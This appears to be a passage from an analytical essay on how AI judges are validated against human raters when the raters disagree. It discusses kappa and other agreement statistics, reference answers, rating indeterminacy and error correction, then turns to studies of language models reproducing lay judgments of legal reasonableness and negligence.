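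The claim that a machine predicts people's marks is only about the results, so the machine can use any method to reach them. Showing that its marks agree with people's therefore supports only that claim. The usual argument for combining machines with people is that people can consider everything the exam is meant to assess, while the machine adds consistency.

Many researchers regard improvement as the ultimate goal, but what it could mean depends on the account of correctness:

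- On the actual-verdict account, a machine can't improve on the official marks, because they are correct by definition. It can only produce the same marks faster or more cheaply.
- On the community account, it can remove individual departures from the usual mark. It would give our essay 14 whoever might otherwise have marked it, but it would keep any prejudice that most markers share.
- On the ideal-reflection account, it could give 15 straight away, and so spare everyone the discussion.
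- On the practice-norms account, it could avoid marks outside the supported range. Moving every essay to the middle of the range would make the marking more uniform without making it more correct.

A board could combine some of these by requiring the machine to give the mark within the supported range that most examiners would give. Identical essays would then get the same mark, and the rule would not imply that an examiner who gave 15 had made a mistake.

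Agreement with markers can't show that a machine marks better than the community usually does, because a better machine and a worse one would both disagree with the community. To tell them apart, the board needs other evidence about the essays on which the machine and the markers disagree. For some parts of a mark, that evidence is factual.

### Facts that evaluators don't decide

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges assess factual correctness. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, each with a reference answer, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators then graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong.

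One question concerns the 2023 expense for a two-year telephone lease that begins on 1 April 2023 and costs $21,000 in total. The answer is nine months' worth, or $7,875. People wrote the accounting standard and could rewrite it, but while the standard is in force, the answer follows from it regardless of what accountants think.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

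| Reference answer given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. Giving it its own answer made it a worse judge on questions it had got wrong, presumably because it then compared good responses with its own mistake. The other judges showed the same broad pattern. When they graded one response at a time, agreement was generally lower, but expert answers still helped.

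The reference answer had to be correct, but a person didn't have to write it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges reached a kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with human-checked GPT-4o answers, compared with 0.46 without a reference. Checking matters because 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

The experiment provides less evidence about standards that the evaluators themselves determine. The researchers chose questions with clear answers and excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. That makes sense in a study of factual correctness, but unclear cases are where a standard is most likely to depend on the evaluators.

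The judges were also older models. A newer model still benefited from reference answers in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan tasks. Across 720 samples, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotations 92.22% of the time with references and 80.83% without them.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, explain the pattern with a simple model. A judge without a reference works out its own answer and approves a response only if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's answer is right and k the number of possible answers, and suppose its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. The judge approves a correct response with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

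$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}.$$

With four possible answers, a judge that is right 70% of the time has an AUC of 0.8. A judge that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing and has an AUC of 0.5. The formula gives an upper limit if the judge and the model it judges tend to make the same mistakes, because the judge then approves more of the wrong answers. If the first judge approved 30% of wrong answers, its AUC would fall to 0.7.

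In the experiments, judges performed at chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. A judge better at mathematics could pass where these failed. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single right answer and no rubric, so it doesn't cover how much credit a bold thesis deserves.

Supplying a reference helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and told thirteen AI judges to grade by the answers supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every response. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 percentage points in the main tests. The judges had almost no trouble when the substitute was an answer they would have given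 themselves, so the difficulty came from the conflict with what they had already learned.

Whether a judge should overrule a reference depends on what makes the answer correct. If the reference gives the wrong date for a battle, a judge that overrules it may be factually right, even though it has disobeyed its instructions. But suppose a mark scheme rewards short introductions, and a model's training has left it favouring long ones. If the examiners set the standard, no independent fact supports the model's choice, and overruling the mark scheme would replace their preference with the model's. Lee and colleagues tested conflicts over facts, so their results don't show how often judges would overrule a standard of this kind.

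AI judges can do well when experts have written a detailed standard. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts and AI judges checked whether responses to 101 tasks met each item of an expert-written rubric. Two experts agreed at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. But the experts had already decided what should count when they wrote the rubric.

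The results were worse in a harder legal setting. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. The examiners found that some answers looked like authentic judicial documents but contained serious errors of reasoning.

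### Correcting the markers or replacing their standard

The case for letting a machine correct human markers can start from consistency, a principle the markers already accept. Ofqual requires exam boards to apply their criteria consistently, whoever the assessor is. By that principle, something has gone wrong if one marker gives an essay 13 and another gives it 16. A machine that always gave it 14 would remove the difference without anyone having to change their idea of a good essay.

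It would also match a randomly chosen marker 55% of the time, while two randomly chosen markers would match each other only about 41% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls AI judges with this kind of advantage "super-consistent", but leaves open whether they are more reliable than people or miss the nuances behind legitimate disagreement.

The percentages can't settle this, because they don't show why the markers disagree. If the 15 markers who would give 16 had misread the mark scheme, the machine would be correcting their mistake. But they may have read it properly and given more weight to originality, as it allows. In that case, the student had a 15% chance of getting a 16 for originality under human marking, and has no chance with the machine. The machine would have narrowed the standard it was brought in to apply more consistently, although nobody on the board decided that originality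 should count for less.

The machine may also repeat the same error on every answer. When ten examiners each mark one of a student's answers, some will be generous and others harsh, so their errors will partly cancel out. But a student whose sentence style leads a machine to take a mark off every answer loses ten marks. Newton (2023), whom Williamson cites, observes that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias, and adds, with only slight irony, that random error is "almost fair by definition" because it favours nobody.

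Checking the machine's consistency wouldn't reveal such a bias. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that consistency statistics calculated without human labels don't show how accurate a judge is.

A better check would be to have the markers discuss the essays on which they and the machine disagree, without telling them the machine's marks. If they find that they had overlooked something and change their mark to the machine's, its mark was right by their own standard. If they consider the reasons for its mark and still reject it, the machine is probably applying a different standard.

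This check relies on ideal reflection, so it can fail when the markers share a prejudice that discussion doesn't remove. On the practice-norms account, a machine, like a lone examiner, could be right without persuading any marker. A language model can generate a defence of its mark that cites the mark scheme and comparable essays, but according to research that Williamson cites, the defence may not reflect how the model arrived at the mark.

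For a single essay, this may not matter, because a good argument supports the mark even if the machine didn't use it to choose the mark. But an argument that played no part in the choice gives the board no reason to expect the machine to mark the next essay well.

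## How can an AI judge be validated when the evaluators disagree?

Developers usually validate an AI judge by asking people to rate a sample of cases and counting how often the judge gives the same ratings. When the people disagree, two developers could test the same judge on the same cases and reach opposite conclusions, because the result depends on how they measure agreement, which answers they let the raters give, and how they combine those answers.

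### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same rating. Suppose two examiners each pass 70% of a batch of essays and agree on 80% of the batch. If each had passed 70% at random, they would on average have both passed 49% of the essays (0.7 × 0.7) and both failed 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on 58% by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

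$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. For the two examiners, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A judge that passes every essay would agree with either examiner on 70% of them, which doesn't look much worse than 80%. But its chance agreement is also 70%, so its kappa is 0.

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely for the same judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, and percentage agreement was at least 33 points higher than kappa for every one of them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

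Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the cases get the same rating. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checking a set of edited texts agreed 92.6% of the time on average, with an average kappa of 0.07. For example, if two examiners each fail five essays out of 100, and no essay is failed by both, they agree on 90 essays. Chance predicts 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. That seems fair if the purpose was to find the weak essays, because the examiners never agreed on one, but harsh if it was to check that most of the batch was sound. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out for this reason and reported alternatives less affected by skewed ratings, such as Gwet's AC1.

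Researchers have not agreed on how high kappa must be to be good enough. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found ten studies that reported kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 between AI judges and human experts. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which tested whether AI systems can diagnose pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions, used 0.70 as a benchmark but did not treat it as a threshold for validity.

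### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Many researchers instead ask whether the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. Falling far short of human agreement is much stronger evidence against a judge than matching or even exceeding it is in the judge's favor.

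Suppose 60% of raters would pass an essay and 40% would fail it. Two raters chosen independently both pass it 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. Like the marking machine that always gave 14, it agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other because it never gives a minority answer, even when the minority has a good reason.

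A judge that always picks the majority verdict agrees with individual raters more than they agree with each other, even when agreement is measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. If raters split 60/40 towards a pass on half the essays and 60/40 towards a fail on the other half, chance agreement is 50%. Two raters then have a kappa of 0.04, while the judge has a kappa of 0.20 with each of them. If the correct result is whatever a simple majority of the community decides, this judge is right about every essay. But if a fail was also defensible for the essays that lean towards a pass, the judge's higher kappa shows only that its verdicts vary less than people's do.

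The comparison can also favour the judge when it is scored against labels that combine several experts, which are easier to match because some of the experts' individual quirks cancel out. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used AI judges to score attempts at scientific discovery, and checked them against five experts. When scoring whether an answer relied on memorisation, the judge had a kappa of 0.77 against the five experts' combined labels, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts. The paper also compared its judges with each expert separately and found kappas of 0.66 to 0.88, which is better evidence.

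Very low human agreement can cause the opposite problem, making a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI judges scored AI-generated reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, the people's agreement was only 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters. The AI judges' agreement with each other was 0.41, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average human score. The paper concludes that the judges shared their own scoring pattern and weren't tracking human judgment.

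That may be right, but an average of three people who barely agree is an unreliable standard. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one person's scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the three-person average. Even a judge that perfectly captured what the three had in common would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48. The judges still fell short of that, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

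### When a rater would accept either answer

A rater may think that two answers are both reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. The discussion so far has assumed that each rater has one opinion about each case. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects validation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Rating indeterminacy means that a case has more than one acceptable rating under the instructions. For example, a comment might be toxic if the speaker is serious and harmless if they are joking, and the instructions may not specify which reading to assume.

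Most validation studies use forced choice, in which the rater must select exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every option the rater thinks could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question about toxicity, the possible response sets are "yes", "no", and "yes or no".

Suppose that for one comment, 20% of raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept either. If those 30% choose at random when the form makes them choose, the forced-choice ratings will be 35% "yes" and 65% "no". In the response sets, however, 50% of raters accept "yes" (20% plus 30%) and 80% accept "no" (50% plus 30%).

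Developers can't infer the response sets from the forced choices. A result of 50% "yes" and 50% "no" could mean that the raters disagree, or that every one of them would accept either answer and picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that more data doesn't help, because even the exact forced-choice percentages determine the response sets only if the task specifies what raters should do when they find several options reasonable, for instance by adding a "maybe" option.

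This affects the choice of judge because people and AI systems may resolve the same doubt differently. If people tended to say "not toxic" when they could accept either answer, and one AI judge tended to say "toxic", that judge would get a poor agreement score even if its response sets matched theirs exactly. Another judge might score better because it also says "not toxic" when in doubt, even though it misunderstands which comments are doubtful.

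The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. Performance here means the extent to which a judge's ratings lead to the same decisions as human ratings, rather than how often its ratings are wrong. In the toxicity task, the decision was whether to filter out a comment, which a moderator might do if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models and a maximum loss of 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first for toxicity by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked second from last. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

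The researchers estimated the human response sets in this comparison from forced choices rather than collecting them, using a parameter, β, for how raters had resolved their doubts. In the paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the results depended heavily on β. Ordinary agreement selected the best judge when β was 0.2 or below, but at 0.3 it selected one with a consistency of 0.55 when another had 0.84. One measure based on response sets also failed when β was 0, selecting a judge with a consistency of 0.06 when the best had 0.61. The experiments show that forced choice can badly mislead developers, but finding out how often it does would require asking people for their response sets directly.

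The first version also includes simulations, which suggest that writing instructions to cover the doubtful cases is an inexpensive improvement. With such instructions, one rating per item selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item under vaguer instructions. Careless rating mattered less than one might expect, because the raters' mistakes affected the scores of all the judges being compared.

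### Three targets for the same ratings

Developers could ask a judge to match the majority label, the whole distribution of ratings, or the set of acceptable ratings. For the comment that 35% of raters call toxic when forced to choose, these targets look like this:

| Target | What the judge should give | How to score it | Account of correctness it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "No" | Percentage agreement or kappa | Community |
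| Distribution of ratings | "Yes" 35%, "no" 65% | Distance between the two distributions | Actual-verdict |
| Acceptable ratings, accepted by at least half of raters | "Yes" or "no" | Whether the judge's answer is in the set | Practice-norms |

Suppose two-thirds of evaluators answer "no", a third answer "yes", and both ratings count as acceptable. A judge that answers "yes" is wrong if it is scored against the majority label but right if it is scored against the set of acceptable ratings. Answering "no" with complete confidence matches the majority label but not the distribution of ratings, because it gives no probability to the "yes" that a third of evaluators chose.

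Using the majority label assumes that whatever most raters say is correct and that even a large minority is mistaken. A small panel can also misidentify the majority view. If 65% of all raters would say "no", a panel of three will return a majority for "yes" about 28% of the time, and a judge that correctly gives the community's answer will then be marked wrong.

Matching the distribution of raters' answers makes most sense when a case goes to whichever rater is free and that rater's answer becomes official. If 65% of raters would say "no," the official answer has a 65% chance of being "no," and a good judge reports that chance. When the correct answer is determined some other way, the distribution still shows how divided people are, but it doesn't tell the judge which answer to give. It also doesn't distinguish people who hold firm views from people who would have accepted either answer.

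The set of acceptable ratings fits the practice-norms account, on which the practice's own reasons may support several answers. But the raters' response sets are only evidence of what those reasons support. The raters could all overlook an acceptable answer, or accept one that the instructions rule out. If the developers *define* an acceptable rating as one that at least half of raters accept, they have returned to the community account and only changed the question they ask the community. They also have to choose the threshold, and at 60%, "yes" would no longer be acceptable for this comment.

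None of the three targets fits the ideal-reflection account, since all of them use what raters think when they first see the case.

### Correcting the judge's errors

Sometimes nobody needs the right rating for each case. A company may only want to know what share of its chatbot's replies are acceptable, and statisticians have long had a method for estimating such a share with an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. (This is a different group from the Lee, Hwang and colleagues who gave judges wrong reference answers.)

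The method uses two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that the judge passes a reply that is truly acceptable, and specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects one that truly isn't. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 500 of 1,000 replies are acceptable, the judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the others. It therefore reports that 60% are acceptable when the true share is 50%. Given the share that the judge passed, p̂, the corrected estimate is

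$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.6 + 0.7 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.5.$$

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the developers need a calibration set of replies that both people and the judge have rated.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rate for each of the six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

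The developers could also skip the judge and estimate the share directly from the human ratings. None of the seven judges tested on this data would have given a more precise estimate. By the paper's formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can help only if both are above about 85%. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

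The correction can also make the estimate worse. Its formula divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), so when J is small, any mistake in the calibration becomes much larger in the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against calibrating a judge on one model's answers and using the result for another's. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when judging those from Gemma 3. In Fiedler's tests, a comparison of models with shared calibration favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

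All of this assumes that each reply has a "true label". Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling their disagreements, and treat the outcome as the truth. If the raters themselves make the answer correct, the procedure helps define the truth, so changing it changes how good the judge is.

Suppose raters split 60/40 on every reply, with the majority choosing "acceptable" for half of the replies and "unacceptable" for the rest, and a judge always picks the majority answer. If the true label is the majority's answer, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 1, and Youden's J is 1. If the true label is the answer of one randomly chosen rater, they are both 0.6, and J is 0.2. If a reply counts as acceptable whenever at least 40% of raters accept it, every reply is acceptable and the judge wrongly rejects half of them. The judge's answers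 are the same in all three cases, and developers can't use a calibration set to determine which of these procedures should define the true label.

Disagreement among users may not matter for a win rate on Chatbot Arena. The win rate is the share of votes a model would win, which is well defined even if there is no fact about which of two replies is better. But disagreement affects how we should interpret the judges' failure to help. If users would split 60/40 over two replies, no judge can correctly predict a single user's vote more than 60% of the time. Part of what the method counts as the judge's error may therefore be disagreement among the users, which a better judge wouldn't remove.

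Exam boards have less use for the method, because it corrects only the total. A board could use it to learn that its machine passes too many essays, but not which essays should have failed.

### Is agreement enough?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with human ratings validates an AI judge only if the human ratings are themselves valid. They looked at how researchers use SummEval, a set of article summaries with human ratings that many studies treat as a standard for testing judges. The original annotators scored the fluency of five summaries side by side, on a scale of 1 to 5, using a written definition. Of three later papers that tested AI judges on these ratings, one gave the judge a new definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3, and another gave no definition. The third kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for interruptions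 in speech. If such a judge's scores correlate well with the human scores, it is unclear what the two sets of scores have in common.

A judge may also ignore the criteria it is given. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a test in which AI judges compare chatbots' replies to 500 difficult requests. Four judges scored each reply for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. On average, the five scores left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Scores for most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between them. The test's final rankings still looked very stable, because the method that turns verdicts into rankings hides these inconsistencies.

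The unexplained variation is not decisive by itself, because human examiners may also form an overall impression that their separate scores don't capture. When the evaluators' judgment determines the correct answer, that impression could be what counts. Scores for safety and style that rise and fall together are much harder to excuse. But the judges in the study were fairly weak models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer ones may separate the criteria better.

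High agreement can even come from features that have little to do with quality. The quality-blind judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* matched most human votes on MT-Bench using only the surface form of the replies. For a standard like helpfulness, a judge should reward formatting if the voters would still prefer the better-formatted reply after thinking about it, because formatting is then part of what they find helpful. But if they would be embarrassed to learn that formatting had swayed them, a judge that agrees with their votes repeats their mistake.

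These criticisms leave open what developers should use in place of agreement. When people's judgments at least partly determine the right answer, no instrument can measure it without them. The critics' own tests also rely on people agreeing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, for example, the annotators who supplied the right answers had to reach an agreement of 0.75.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be checked without human graders. The researchers compared five candidate judges for an AI system that coaches dental hygiene students. The checks exposed some real problems, such as replies that had been cut short and one judge's reports of false statements that no other judge had noticed. But the researchers acknowledge that judges can agree with each other and all be wrong. Only experts grading independently, without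 seeing the judges' scores, could show whether the judges agree with expert judgment, and no expert has yet graded the replies.

Apart from checks against facts and written rules, it seems right that the evidence for an AI judge has to come from its agreement with people. But a single overall figure isn't enough. A judge with 80% agreement might differ from people only on cases that also divide them, or it might fail on cases that every person finds easy. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point, that aggregate agreement reveals little about whether people and AI judges find the same cases hard. Developers can find out by collecting several ratings per case and reporting the clear and divided cases separately. Disagreement with a unanimous panel is strong evidence against a judge, unless the whole panel has overlooked something.

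If raters have discussed their reasons and still disagree about a case, asking more raters will only measure the disagreement more precisely. An exam board that needs a single mark then has to adopt a rule for such cases and test whether the AI judge follows it. Ofqual, for example, lets the original mark stand if it is defensible.

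## How well do language models reproduce judgments of legal reasonableness?

An exam board testing a marking machine can assume that the machine should agree with good examiners, but in negligence law it is disputed whether an AI judge should agree with ordinary people. Agreement seems the obvious target because juries usually decide what reasonable care required. On several theories of reasonable care, however, ordinary people can be wrong about it, and a machine that reproduced their judgments would repeat their mistakes.

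### Four readings of the reasonable person

Suppose a shop leaves a spill on the floor for twenty minutes and a customer slips on it. If the reasonable person is the average person, the shop was careless if most shops would have cleaned up sooner. Under the Hand formula, B < P × L, it was careless if cleaning up sooner would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. On a third reading, based on community convention, it was careless if it took longer than people there agree a shop should take. On a fourth, reasonable care is a moral ideal, so the shop has to do what it owes its customers, even if no other shop does it and no customer expects it.

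In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) distinguishes average conduct from convention. A convention needs some public agreement, so common conduct isn't enough to establish one. For example, most drivers might glance at their phones in slow traffic while agreeing that nobody should.

Courts have been reluctant to let common practice settle what is reasonable, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, the case about tugs without radios. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014). It held that the court itself determines how the reasonable person would behave, by applying a legal standard. Evidence about the circumstances may help the court, but a party can't prove the standard by calling ordinary people to say what they would have done. A survey of ordinary people, or a language model that imitated one, presumably couldn't prove it either.

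American law gives ordinary people a larger role, as jurors, but little guidance on which reading of reasonableness to use. Sheppard draws on Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt's review of every state's model jury instructions. No state's instructions mention average conduct, and only South Carolina's describe what an average person would do. Outside Louisiana, courts generally don't ask juries to apply the Hand formula in negligence cases either.

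### What ordinary people count as reasonable

If the instructions leave the choice to jurors, it matters how people without legal training understand "reasonable". In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia asked people for either the average, the ideal or the reasonable number for such things as the weeks a person waits for a criminal trial. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, report that the reasonable number fell between the other two, as Tobia had predicted. For example, someone who thinks that building projects finish six weeks late on average, and ideally would finish on time, might call a three-week delay reasonable.

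According to Sheppard, the average failed to predict the reasonable amount in one of Tobia's three experiments. In the other two, the average did predict the reasonable amount, but the average and the ideal together predicted it better. People seem to combine what usually happens with what ought to happen when they judge what is reasonable.

*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger 2021) reports four experiments in which people without legal training read about accidents and judged whether the defendant had been negligent. Their judgments consistently depended on how other people behave, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. According to Sheppard, participants found the defendant negligent 77.3% of the time when they learned that 90% of people would have avoided the injury, compared with 50.5% when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made almost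 no difference (66.5% against 63.3%). An older survey by Kip Viscusi also found that 500 jury-eligible Americans did poorly at following the Hand formula.

These results are evidence against the Hand formula as a description of how jurors think, but they don't show that jurors equate reasonable with average. Half of the judgments went against the defendant even when only 10% of people would have avoided the injury. Jaeger also considers an "aspirational" version, in which the reasonable person behaves like the better-than-average members of a community. The later experiments found some support for both the average and aspirational versions, and which one people use may depend on the context. Custom could matter less in a courtroom than it did here, because real trials may not supply such exact percentages.

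### Repeating the experiments with language models

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated one of Jaeger's experiments and two other studies with language models in place of people. The models judged cases instead of defining reasonable care, because they could recite a definition from a textbook. Each version of a case had its own session, with conditions assigned at random, because the difference between two versions shown together would hint at what the experimenter was looking for. Sessions shared no memory, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other. In some runs the model also had to play a persona, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat. Altogether the models made nearly 10,000 decisions.

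In the negligence study, seven models rated defendants' negligence on a 21-point scale. The table shows how many points each change added to the average score.

| Change in the scenario | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of not | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

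The replication succeeded by Arbel's standard, which is that the models' judgments move in the same direction as people's. Custom affected the models' judgments more than cost did, and with personas this was true of every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Legal textbooks tend to rank cost above custom, so Arbel infers that the models learned from how people talk about carelessness, not just from legal doctrine.

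The effect sizes fit that explanation less well. Custom moved people's judgments about 4.5 times as much as cost did. The ratio was 2.2 for models with personas and only 1.3 for models without them. The models without personas therefore gave cost nearly as much weight as custom, which is somewhat closer to the textbook account than people's judgments were.

People may care about cost more than the original study could detect. Its estimate of 1.11 was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.56. Arbel suggests a larger study, which would be worth doing, but 4.41 is so far above that range that a small sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some models came closer than others. Mistral Medium's figures were 7.42 for custom and 1.69 for cost.

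The second replication used a scenario from Roseanna Sommers's *Commonsense Consent* (2020). A customer buys an item only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, but also that he had consented *more* in that version. Seven of the eight models rated the lie about points as more important, and seven rated consent higher in that version.

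The match is impressive because the pattern is odd and legal doctrine would not predict it. But on a seven-point scale, people rated consent to the purchase without points at 4.72, leaning slightly towards consent, while the models with personas rated it at 2.42, leaning clearly against. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to find consent. A court has to decide whether there was consent, so knowing that there was more of it than in another case helps little.

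The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerned a $2.99 fee in a contract's fine print that the seller had promised not to charge. Arbel used it to compare the models with both lay people and people with legal training. All eight models rated the fee as more enforceable than consented to, and more consented to than fair. Both groups of people gave the same order, so it doesn't show which group the models resemble. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to the lay group's, but a split like that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). Personas moved six of the eight closer to lay people.

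Arbel concludes that the models are better at showing what tends to matter than how much it matters. That seems fair, although the large samples make the evidence look stronger than it is. Every session with a model draws on the same learning, so running a thousand sessions is more like questioning one person a thousand times, wiping their memory in between, than questioning a thousand people. The extra sessions measure that model more precisely but don't show that other models would give similar answers. Counting models instead of sessions avoids this problem, but there are only eight, and they probably learned from much of the same text.

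The models' training data could also have included material about the original studies, all published by 2021. Using separate sessions doesn't keep this material from affecting the answers, because a model that has learned that people punish departures from custom can reproduce that pattern in each session. Arbel acknowledges that some such leakage is possible.

### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

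Patel and colleagues compared people's and models' amounts directly. They put 25 questions, including Tobia's original 13, to 500 people and 26 models from six companies. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. Each model answered every question 20 times, without a persona. The table shows the median answers for six of the questions that Patel and colleagues single out.

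| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant for removal from the country | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
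| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

The paper concludes that the models track people fairly well and that the two don't diverge wildly on any question. Yet the distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and on 19 of them the models tended to answer higher or lower than people. With hundreds of answers to each question, even modest differences can be statistically significant, so their size matters more. One way to measure it is to draw a model's answer and a person's answer at random and see how often the model's is higher. A result near 50% means that neither tends to be higher. Only four questions gave results above 80% or below 20%, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the result for immigrant detention was 94%, and the gap between the models' 90 days and people's 10 seems like a wild divergence.

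Patel and colleagues think that the answers to such questions are unlikely to be in the models' training data. For a few questions, though, the law already provides an answer. A federal statute generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, the models nearly always answered 24 hours, which California law presumes is reasonable. The models may have recalled these rules when answering questions on which people were expressing a view.

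Recall might also explain part of what the paper describes as a tilt towards government and corporations. The models allowed longer detentions, longer waits for trial and longer bans on working for competitors than people did. Other answers in the same data contradict this pattern. The models would let a city charge less for a permit to demonstrate in a park, and they tolerated fewer data breaches at technology companies. The pollution question is ambiguous, because a "reasonable" likelihood of polluting again could be a forecast or a limit on what we should tolerate. The models' answer of 30%, compared with people's 50%, is more favourable to the company as a forecast but stricter as a limit. The tilt is clearest on police and immigration powers, and the authors treat it as a preliminary finding.

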